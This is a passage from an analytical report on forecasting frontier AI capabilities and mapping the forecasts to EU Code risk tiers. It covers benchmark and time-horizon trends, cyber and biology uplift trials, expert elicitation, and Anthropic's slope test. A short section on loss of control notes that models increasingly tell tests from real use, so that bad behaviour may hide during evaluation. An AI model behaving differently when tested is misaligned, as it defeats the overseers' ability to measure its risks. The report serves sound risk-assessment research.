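The average is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. But three questions are too few to judge a forecaster's accuracy. If OpenAI had not changed the weapons rating, the average would have been 0.12.

Forecasts given as ranges can be checked for coverage, which is how often the ranges contain the actual outcome. An 80% interval should contain it about eight times out of ten, and a forecaster whose 80% intervals do so only five times out of ten is overconfident. Coverage has to be read together with width, because a very wide interval is almost always right. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) gave a 95% interval of August 2025 to May 2033 for the date when AI agents would match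 human experts on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. Agents had done so by the end of 2025, which was inside the interval, but the interval was nearly eight years wide, so a provider could hardly have planned with it.

### Benchmark scores one year ahead

Pimpale and colleagues compared six forecasting methods. The one-step methods predict a benchmark score directly from a model's release date or training compute:

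score = σ(a·x + b)

Here x is the date or the logarithm of compute, and σ is the same S-shaped function as in the ECI. The two-step methods first predict a general measure of capability, z, and then convert it into a benchmark score:

z = c·x + d

score = σ(e·z + f)

They tried two versions of z. One is a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose the better of two models' answers. The other, PC-1, is a weighted combination of benchmark scores that captures most of the differences between models. Using two steps lets each draw on different data. The straight line needs only the best models of their time, while the S-curve can use all models.

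For the backtest, they sorted 38 models by release date into four groups, fitted each method to the earlier groups and predicted the scores of the best models in the next. Predicting PC-1 from the release date and then the benchmark score from PC-1 had the smallest typical error, 8 percentage points. Using the Arena rating instead of PC-1 gave an error of 9.5 points, and predicting the score directly from the date gave 12.5. The largest error, almost 20 points, came from predicting the Arena rating from compute and then the score from that rating.

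Pimpale and colleagues chose the Arena rating for their real forecasts because it was available for almost all leading models. Some periods in the backtest were only two months long, so the backtest was weak evidence of how well the method would forecast a year ahead.

With simple tools, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. With the best publicly known software around it, the same model solved 62%. The forecasters therefore made separate forecasts for January 2026, predicting that simple agents would solve 54% and the best agents 87%.

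The AI Digest survey covered the same three benchmarks and two more, so its median forecasts can be compared with the curve. The table uses the forecasts for the best agents where there are any:

| Benchmark | Score at the start of the survey | Survey median | Pimpale and colleagues | Score at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 66% | 82% |
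| RE-Bench (human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 0.73 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | none | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | none | 40.7% |

The forecast curve was 6 points too high for SWE-bench Verified and 16 points too low for Cybench. Judging by the curve's slope, the SWE-bench score came about three months later than forecast and the Cybench score about six months earlier. The error on RE-Bench was much larger, but that comparison is rough because the forecast was based on agents that METR had done little to optimise, and the final score covers only five of the seven problems.

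Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low, because they were fitted almost entirely to models that predate reasoning models. The survey's respondents could allow for reasoning models, and OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open. That probably helped them on RE-Bench. On Cybench, their forecasts were slightly less accurate than the fitted curve. Epoch AI read the few dozen explanations that respondents gave and suggests this was because some did not extrapolate the existing trend and many thought companies would be reluctant to report high scores on a hacking test.

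The respondents were not typical forecasters. AI Digest recruited them mainly through its newsletter and posts on X, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Yet even they underestimated the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI by almost half, forecasting $16 billion when the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

### Forecasts for the end of 2026

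On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast the longest 50% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, her 20th percentile was about 15 hours, and her 80th percentile was about 40 hours. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about 5 hours. She explained on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the trend since 2019 implied slightly less than 20 hours, and that she added a few hours in case the faster recent trend continued.

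Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. Cotra did not take that number literally, but the model had solved, at least once, 14 of the 19 software tasks in METR's suite that were longer than 8 hours. She no longer found it plausible that agents would fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress. Her new guess for the horizon at that point was over 100 hours.

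The revision now looks too large. Faisal reports a working week from METR's November update, which is roughly 40 hours and matches the 80th percentile of Cotra's original forecast. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the trend would add only about 10 more hours by 31 December.

The horizon would have to double about every three and a half months to grow from 12 hours in February to 100 in December, and that rate is very close to METR's latest figure. The revised forecast therefore probably failed because its 12-hour starting point was too high, or because METR's new tasks are harder than its old ones of the same length. METR's old suite cannot show which explanation is right, because only five of its tasks take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*.

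The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), most of these superforecasters were among the most accurate 2% in a year of a US government forecasting tournament. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the panel forecast the longest 80% time horizon by the end of the year. The medians were 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 hours for superforecasters, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, METR published an estimate of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

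A rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months implies a doubling time of about seven months, the same as METR's original estimate from March 2025. The 131-day doubling time that METR had published in January would have given a forecast of nearly 6 hours. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reports that he forecast 6 hours.

Todd did worse on FrontierMath. As a member of the panel in August 2025, he forecast a score of 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most. Models reached 40% in 2025 and 94% by September 2026. More than six months before Todd's forecast, the AI Digest respondents had forecast 40% for the end of 2025, so later information did not make the panel more accurate.

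AI Digest repeated its survey for 2026. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the survey closed on 25 January and covers benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up work. The outcomes will not be known until the end of the year. One question, on the doubling time of METR's time horizon, also has a prediction market, Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026*. At one point, traders gave 70% to a doubling time below 4.5 months and 5% to one above seven. Early in the year, two forecasters at the AI Futures Project also shortened their estimates, one from 5.5 months to 4 and the other to 4.5 (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

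### Forecasts several years ahead

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on threats to humanity with 169 experts and superforecasters. Of its 172 questions, 38 have come due, four of them on AI benchmarks and a mathematics contest. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened:

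| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| AI's score on MMLU (exam questions) | 25% | 7.2% |
| AI's score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The same superforecasters and experts were too optimistic about green technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Their errors on AI therefore do not come from a general habit of underestimating technology.

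Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did not beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend. The group's median was much more accurate than a typical individual, but there was no evidence that it beat the algorithm either. This is encouraging for trend forecasts, but many of the questions were about quantities that change slowly or events that were unlikely, where a simple rule does well.

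Another long-range forecast seems to have missed by decades. Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which over 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open mathematical problem as hard as a Millennium Prize problem. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd himself had given AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium-level problem by the end of 2027.

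The forecast closest to a risk in the Code concerns biological weapons. For *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts and 22 strong general forecasters when AI would match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most expected this to happen after 2030, but according to the study, o3 had already done it by April 2025.

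The experts had also estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. Their median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the virologists. AI had already matched them, so anyone who used the lower number because the capability seemed years away was using a fifth of the risk that the experts had estimated for those conditions.

### Forecasts that were too fast

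The best-known forecast is *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI automates its own development within about two years. Its publisher, the AI Futures Project, graded the first year in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and found that quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace. For example, the scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, when the best score was 74.5%. According to Todd, later grading raised the overall figure to between 70% and 90%.

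These percentages depend on how the grader counts. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75% instead of 65%, but almost half of them concern compute, so the AI Futures Project prefers to average by category. Its result for time horizons varies even more, depending on which forecast it uses for comparison. Progress matched a central run of its forecasting model almost exactly, but was only 66% as fast as the curve it had originally published, which contained an error.

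Forecasters also overestimated how much practical help AI would provide in biology. In a randomised trial, 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks needed to reconstruct a virus, some with the internet alone and others with AI models from mid-2025 as well. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compares the results with earlier predictions by 77 forecasters of how many novices would complete all three core tasks. The median forecast was 12% without AI and 27% with it. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, and the difference between them was not statistically significant.

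Superforecasters came closest, with a median of 16% for the AI group, and virologists were furthest off at 40%, although the differences between groups were not significant. This reverses the result of the 2022 tournament, where superforecasters did worse than experts on AI questions. Neither group is reliably better, so a provider that consults only one of them risks choosing the less accurate one.

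### What the misses have in common

Between 2022 and 2026, forecasters who were not already expecting rapid progress usually underestimated AI's test scores and time horizons. They also underestimated AI revenue. But forecasts were not always too low, since these forecasters overestimated how much AI would help in the laboratory. The AI Digest respondents also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, when only about 0.6% did.

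Much of the error in forecasts of test results came from the structural break of 2024, when progress sped up. Todd says that in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. Cotra and the panel also gave a lot of weight to the older, slower rate in their forecasts of 24 hours and 3.4 hours.

If one unexpected change explains many of the misses, they are not independent evidence of a permanent bias. Counting the forecasts that were too low also overstates the evidence, because many of them concern the same few benchmarks and models. If progress slowed, forecasters who had adopted the fast trend would forecast too high for the same reason that they used to forecast too low. A provider should therefore not simply multiply its forecasts by a correction factor, which would have improved the Cybench forecast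 but made the SWE-bench forecast worse.

Errors tend to grow with the length of the forecast, as expected if the growth rate is wrong. But the panel's 2026 forecast was wrong even over a short horizon, since models had nearly reached the level forecast for December by May. The error came partly from an outdated starting point. Todd dates the 3-hour result to April, so models were probably already well above the 1.5 hours that the panel started from. The AI Digest respondents likewise started from a revenue figure that was months old. A provider can avoid this mistake more easily than outsiders because it can test its newest model before they see it.

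Todd also misread S-curves by treating a rise from 2% to 4% as equivalent to one from 10% to 12%. On the steep early part of the curve, it takes about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. The two-step method prevents this error by forecasting an index and then converting the result into a benchmark score.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems can now make such forecasts themselves. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the bots trailed by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 in summer 2026. The latest gap is far too small to be statistically significant. Human professionals still held the top four individual places, and a team of all 274 bots lost by 12 points.

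The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reaches a similar conclusion using different questions. However, the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions for this comparison in 2024 and uses statistical extrapolation to compare them with newer models. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* criticises the old baseline and points out that Metaculus's contests use only short-term questions. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but its objection about short-term questions is sound. The 297 questions in the spring contest all resolved between January and May (Metaculus, 2026), while a tier-crossing date may be years away.

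Bots appeal to providers mainly because of their low cost. A provider can have them forecast every tier and update the forecasts whenever a new model comes out, which would be impractical with a panel of experts. But matching professionals on general questions does not show that bots are good at forecasting AI, a subject on which skilled human forecasters have a poor record. The provider would first have to score the bots on AI questions that resolved after their training data ends. It should also include bots built on other companies' models, so that it does not rely solely on its own model to forecast how soon that model's successor will be dangerous.

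## Can a general trend say anything about a specific risk?

A general trend can warn a provider that a specific risk needs closer testing, but it cannot show how large the risk is. The Code's four compulsory risks concern weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and manipulation, whereas most trends measure something else, such as computing power, mathematics or programming. An argument that starts from the trend and ends at the risk is a chain:

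general trend → skill in the dangerous field → help to a real attacker → probability and severity of harm

Each step from a general trend to a specific risk needs its own evidence. A provider may know how fast general scores are rising without knowing whether models' hacking skill is rising with them, whether criminals could use that skill, or whether more of their attacks would succeed.

### Does hacking skill follow general skill?

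The link between general and dangerous skills is strongest for cyberattacks, because hacking draws on the same programming and reasoning as ordinary software work. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) describes tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 68.6% on expert-level hacking tasks and another company's model scored 71.4%. AISI suggested that the skill may be a by-product of general progress in autonomy, reasoning and coding. The two companies reached a similar level at about the same time, which is consistent with that explanation but also with both having trained their models to hack.

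Even when a general trend is linked to a specific risk, a forecast based on that trend can be inaccurate. Pimpale and colleagues predicted scores on the hacking benchmark Cybench from a general rating, and their forecast was much too low.

A provider can avoid this inference by extending a trend in hacking test results instead. In *extending cyber task horizons*, Peters (2025) applied METR's time-horizon method to five cybersecurity benchmarks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* covers a second series, based on AISI's own tasks. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a third, from the research firm Lyptus Research.

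| Series | Success rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Peters, June 2025 | 50% | about 5 months |
| AISI, estimate of November 2025 | 50% and 80% | 8 months |
| AISI, estimate of February 2026, since late 2024 | 80% | 4.7 months |
| Lyptus Research in The Decoder, since 2019 | 50% | 9.8 months |
| Lyptus Research in The Decoder, since 2024 | 50% | 5.7 months |

Both estimates of the doubling time in recent years are about five months, close to the 4.2 months that AISI calculates from METR's software data at the same 80% success rate. The time horizons differ more. Peters estimated about 6 minutes for the best models of June 2025, and Lyptus estimated about three hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and another model eight months later. Treating the two figures as one trend would imply a doubling every seven weeks, much faster than either series shows, so much of the gap must come from different tasks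 and test conditions. A risk tier that begins at "four-hour hacking tasks" therefore means little unless the provider also names the test.

AISI's trend seemed robust because leaving out any one model still gave a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed far above the trend. Leaving out single models can show whether a trend depends on one unusual result, but not whether the trend is about to change. AISI does not yet know whether the two models are part of a new, faster trend.

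AISI's tasks may be too easy to settle the question. Mythos Preview solved all six tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt, even though AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens. Without that limit, models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon.

AISI also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack in many steps. With 10 million tokens per attempt on a 32-step range, the average number of completed steps rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o in August 2024 to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, or less than half a step a month. By May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the whole attack in 6 of 10 attempts. AISI now allows up to 100 million tokens per attempt. In the earlier tests, this tenfold increase improved results by at most 59%, so the larger budget probably explains only part of the jump.

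AISI cautions that its evidence does not show when AI will reach any particular threshold, but a provider has to estimate this for its tier-crossing date. The evidence also does not show how well the models would do against defended systems in the real world.

### Does hacking skill help real attackers?

AISI commissioned a randomised trial from the research institute RAND to find out whether AI helps less skilled attackers. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) gave half of 157 participants access to leading 2025 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The participants then attempted three complete attacks. Most differences between the groups were not statistically significant, and almost everyone failed the harder attacks with or without AI. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate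 by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for people with technical experience.

Four weeks later, RAND published a follow-up with a very different result. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a programming agent, using models available in April 2026. The agent solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, from simple prompts that contained no real knowledge of hacking.

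The models had improved, but the way people used them had also changed. In the trial, a person had to understand a chatbot's advice and carry it out, whereas the agent carried out the attack itself. A provider that combined the trial's weak effect with a newer capability trend would have assumed that the human was still the bottleneck. Neither study included defenders who could notice an attack and respond, so the agent's success does not show how it would do against a well-protected company.

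Attackers also need access to a capable model. AISI estimates that the best open-weight model of June 2026 was four to seven months behind the leading closed models at hacking, compared with six to ten months in earlier measurements. A closed model's safeguards may therefore delay attackers by only about half a year.

### Has better hacking led to more harm?

AI appears to be finding software flaws on a large scale. Bogaart and colleagues cite Emberson's count, in which 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious flaws in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos Preview. The count does not measure how much harm attackers did. Defenders may account for part of the increase, because Anthropic's partners had been using Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws before its public release.

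The effect on harm depends on what attackers do with the flaws. If they exploited a constant share, 3.5 times as many disclosures would mean 3.5 times as many exploited flaws. But if defenders used the same models to fix flaws sooner, that share could fall, and the number of exploited flaws might not rise. The number of exploited flaws would also be a poor measure of damage, because a single flaw may affect one company or thousands.

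There is less evidence about actual attacks. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) cites security analyses by AI companies that found malicious actors and state-linked groups using AI tools in their cyber operations. These analyses show that real attackers use AI, but not how much more damage they do with it. At AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, the cyber time horizon grows almost sixfold in a year. These sources contain no comparable series for harm, so a provider cannot assume that damage grows as fast.

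### Why strong biology scores did not predict practical help

For biological weapons, the best evidence concerns whether a model's skill makes it useful. Models had already done very well on written tests, including the virology test on which o3 matched top experts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) then tested whether o3 and other leading models could help beginners do the practical work.

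This is the trial in which 153 novices did less well than forecasters had predicted. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet, while the other 77 could also use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with their safety classifiers switched off. The participants worked alone, in 39 four-hour sessions, on five tasks that together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff judging the results did not know which group each sample came from.

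Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate to about a quarter or multiplied it by more than two and a half. Because so few people completed the tasks, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success.

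Other results suggest a modest benefit. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks. For growing cells, its success rate was 69%, compared with 55% for the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also got further through the intermediate steps. Combining all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62.

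They offer several reasons why the test scores were a poor guide:

- Experts write the test questions in technical language. Beginners may not know what to ask or recognise a wrong answer.
- Written tests do not measure manual skill. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.
- Models often gave wrong answers in a task that required DNA analysis. The AI group requested materials sooner, but got them right no more often.
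- Participants may not have known how to get the best out of the models. However, those who used AI more did not do better at growing cells.

Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate, because models and users will improve. RAND's cyber results show how quickly such a finding can go out of date. Practical biology may change more slowly, since a software agent cannot handle laboratory samples without robots or a person.

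The probability of an actual attack is even harder to establish. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) points out that the lack of biological attacks in recent years at least sets an upper limit. If an event with a constant yearly probability p has not happened in n years, the 95% upper limit for p is roughly 3/n. Thirty years without an attack would put this limit at about 10%. That is far too loose to check whether the risk of a major human-caused epidemic is 0.3% or 1.5% a year, the figures the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave for a world without and with highly capable AI.

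### Where there is no trend to extend

Forecasters have much less evidence for loss of control and harmful manipulation. Tests for both are at an early stage, according to Vanschoren (2025) in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre.

The one growing series he lists under loss of control is METR's time horizon, which measures whether a model can work on long tasks without help. A model would probably need that ability to escape human control, but the time horizon does not measure whether it would try. Measures of how well AI can automate AI research have the same limitation.

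There is also no obvious reason why a model's tendency to disobey or deceive should follow a smooth curve. A change in training could make the next version behave better or worse even if its capabilities stay the same. Test results are hard to interpret too because, as Bengio and colleagues warn, models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. If bad behaviour becomes rarer in tests, the models may have become safer or better at recognising tests.

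For manipulation, Vanschoren's examples include MakeMePay, in which one AI tries to persuade another to transfer money, and OpenDeception, which simulates scenarios such as telephone fraud. These tests can show what a model does today, but they do not provide years of comparable results with human targets. Bengio and colleagues report that AI-generated content can be as effective as human-written content in experiments. That gives a provider a starting level but no growth rate. A provider that used the growth rate of a general index instead would be assuming that persuasion improves as fast as mathematics and programming.

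### Asking experts to cross the gap

Where measurements are lacking, a provider can ask experts to estimate what a benchmark score means for a risk, a method called expert elicitation. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. They studied one step of a cyberattack, in which a criminal group that has already tricked its way into a large company creates and installs malware.

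The experts started from a 25% chance that the group would succeed without AI. They then looked at five Cybench tasks, which had taken the fastest human teams between 7 minutes and 5.5 hours. For each task, they estimated the group's chance of success if this was the hardest task its AI could solve. They gave a first estimate alone, discussed it in one of two groups and then revised it. These are the average final estimates of the five experts who answered for every task:

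| Fastest human time for the hardest task AI can solve | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 26% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% |
| 123 minutes | 39% | 30% |
| 244 minutes | 58% | 33% |
| 330 minutes | 72% | 38% |

Group A reasoned that many criminals have limited technical skills, so an AI that could solve the hard tasks would help them a lot. Group B thought that solving isolated puzzles is weak evidence that an AI could help with real malware, which involves many connected problems. Better benchmark data would not resolve this disagreement, because both groups had the same scores. A trial with human participants would address it more directly.

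There were only five experts and two groups, so the gap between the columns may partly reflect who was in each discussion. Murray and colleagues also had to discard answers from two experts who had misunderstood the question, and some participants felt that seeing the tasks in order of difficulty raised their estimates.

### How errors multiply

Suppose a provider's current model can solve the 42-minute task, and a trend suggests that its next model might solve the 330-minute one. In the made-up case below, criminals launch 50 attacks of this kind a year, all the other steps together succeed 10% of the time, and a successful attack costs $10 million. Expected damage is

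D = number of attacks · 0.1 · chance of creating the malware · damage per success

Without AI, this is 50 · 0.1 · 0.25 · $10 million, or $12.5 million a year. If the next model does solve the 330-minute task, the figure rises to $19 million using group B's estimate and $36 million using group A's. But the model may fall short of the trend, and AI may also lead to more attacks or costlier ones:

| | Low | High | High divided by low |
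|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of creating the malware | 28% | 72% | 2.6 |
| Attacks per year | 50 | 100 | 2 |
| Damage per success | $10 million | $15 million | 1.5 |
| Expected damage per year | $14 million | $108 million | 7.7 |

The low figure of 28% is group B's estimate for a model that can still solve only the 42-minute task. No input varies by more than a factor of 2.6, but the result varies almost eightfold. It ranges from barely any increase in damage due to AI to an almost ninefold increase.

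Combining all the extremes exaggerates the uncertainty if the errors are independent, since they would partly cancel out. If r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the ratios in the last column and each range has the same probability of containing the true value, the combined ratio R is then roughly

ln R = √((ln r₁)² + (ln r₂)² + (ln r₃)²)

This gives a factor of about 3.5 instead of 7.7. But an expert who expects AI to be very useful for writing malware may also expect it to increase the number of attacks, so the errors are probably not independent. The true range would then be between the two.

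### Larger risk models

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built complete models of nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model combines the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the probability of success at every step, and the damage. To get a distribution of yearly losses, the researchers drew thousands of random sets of values from ranges that experts estimated. Each set comes from a single expert, so an optimist's estimates are not mixed with a pessimist's.

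Nine cybersecurity experts made estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. Because asking experts about every scenario would have taken too long, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts for the rest. Where they could compare the two, the AI's probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The humans' estimate of the total increase in risk was in some cases more than ten times the AI's.

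In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI models of late 2025 increased the expected damage. The distributions also became wider as the assumed capability rose, so the estimates are least certain for the future models that forecasts cover. The researchers recommend against using the exact numbers for decisions yet. They see more value in learning where experts disagree and which new tests would reduce the uncertainty most.

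The mapping also ends at the hardest benchmark task. Models were already solving most of Cybench at the end of 2025. Once they solve all of it, a general index can keep rising while the estimated risk stays the same, because nobody asked the experts about harder tasks.

The same team intends its method for all four risks that the Code requires providers to assess, but has tested it mainly on cyberattacks. The method compares the risk with AI to a baseline without AI, and no such baseline exists for loss of control. Experts can still estimate that risk numerically, but they have no past frequency to start from.

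### Using capability only as a trigger

A provider needs far less of the chain if it uses general capability only to decide when to run more specific tests. Vanschoren proposes a two-tier system of this kind. All general-purpose models would first take a fairly cheap set of capability benchmarks, along with quick tests for manipulation and loss of control. Models that exceed a capability threshold or show warning signs would then undergo more expensive tests for specific risks, such as weapons or cyberattacks.

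For this purpose, the system relies only on the assumption that models with weak general skills are unlikely to be dangerous in a specific field, so nobody has to estimate how many attacks would succeed or how much damage they would do. There is good reason to set the threshold low, because an assumption that puts it too high may leave a dangerous model untested, while one that puts it too low makes the provider pay for some unnecessary tests.

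Vanschoren acknowledges that a model can have mediocre general scores and still be dangerous in one field. He would therefore also send models meant for high-risk fields to the second tier, whatever their scores. He suggests reviewing benchmarks and thresholds every six months, because fixed tests become obsolete.

A trend forecast can help a provider prepare for such a trigger. If the forecast is that the next model could pass the threshold in as little as six months, the provider can start recruiting biologists or building harder hacking tests now. If the forecast is too early, the tests are ready before they are needed, but the error does not put an unsafe model on sale.

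The proposal has no legal force. It is Vanschoren's own opinion, not the Commission's, and he wrote it before the Code was final. Its main purpose is to help decide which models belong in the systemic-risk class. A provider that follows the Code must assess all four compulsory risks even if its model stays below the threshold. It could use the trigger to decide when and how thoroughly to test, but not to leave a risk out.

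## How have providers and the AI Office used forecasts so far?

Anthropic has published the most detailed example of a provider using a capability trend in a risk decision. The company compares its recent progress with an older trend line to judge whether AI is speeding up AI research. Other providers have published much less, and public forecasts of when a model will cross a risk tier are hard to find. The AI Office and the companies that signed the Code have discussed pooling such forecasts.

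### Anthropic's slope test

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, includes a threshold for AI that accelerates AI research. When Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026, it asked whether AI was helping the company make two years' progress in one. Such a speed-up would matter for every other risk too, because models would cross all the risk tiers sooner.

Anthropic looks for it with its own version of the ECI, called the AECI. According to Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview (a report on the model's tests and risks), the index covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few models have results on both the public and the internal benchmarks, so AECI and ECI scores are not directly comparable.

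Anthropic takes the Claude models that set a record on this index, chooses a break point, and fits one straight line before it and another after it:

slope ratio = recent gain per year / earlier gain per year

A ratio of 2 means progress has doubled in speed. Anthropic tried each of the three models before Mythos Preview as the break point and got ratios from 1.86 to 4.3.

The range is so wide because the recent line covers only a short period. After releasing Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic reported that its eight record-setting models up to Claude Opus 4.6 had gained about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above that line, or five months ahead of it. Suppose that the model at the break point was exactly on the line and that Mythos Preview followed T years later. Then

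slope ratio = 1 + 5.8/(13.6 · T)

The ratio is about 1.9 if T is six months and 3.6 if T is two months, even though the jump is the same size. A provider that reports only one ratio has therefore made a choice of T for the reader that strongly affects the result.

Claude Opus 4.7 scored only about 1.0 point above the old line, which is within the range of error. This is not much evidence that the jump was temporary, because Opus 4.7 scored lower than Mythos Preview, which Anthropic already had. Opus 4.7 therefore set no record, and the ratio doesn't include it.

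To check whether every new model looks like a break in the trend when it first appears, Anthropic also recalculated the index as of each past release date, using only the data available at the time. It then removed groups of benchmarks and models to see how much the ratio changed. Its greatest remaining worry was the choice of benchmarks, since a different reasonable set could make Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker. Most of the benchmarks were also too easy for the model, so its score had large error bars.

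### Why Anthropic concluded that AI was not the cause

A steeper trend line does not show what caused the change. Anthropic interviewed the people behind the main advances, who said that AI had not helped them significantly. It called these interviews its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it could least support in public, because the details were sensitive.

Another argument was that older and weaker models had helped to build Mythos Preview, so the slope could not show how much Mythos Preview itself would speed up the development of its successors. This is correct, but it also means that a normal slope would not have shown that the model was unable to accelerate research. The test can detect a model that accelerates research only after that model has helped to build the next one.

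Anthropic's technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Because research also needs computing power for experiments, Anthropic estimated that overall progress sped up by less than a factor of two. It estimated that doubling the pace would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger. Staff also made several early claims that the model had produced a major research contribution on its own, but when Anthropic followed up, the contributions turned out to be smaller than claimed. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

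The decision rested mainly on the judgement of the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, who concluded from employees' daily experience that the model was not close to replacing research scientists and engineers. In a survey of 18 people, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months' work on the software around it. One in 18 is 6%, but even if the 18 were a random sample, the share of all staff who thought the model could already do this could be as high as 27%.

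Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold, but it was less confident than it had been for any earlier model. The trend led Anthropic to look more closely but did not determine its conclusion.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

In May 2026, METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's previous risk report, from February. In that report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research in any field. METR found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

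Much of the criticism concerned a staff survey like the one for Mythos Preview. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and how Anthropic had framed the questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". The argument also left out the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research well before automating all of it.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. It would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, such as internal tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

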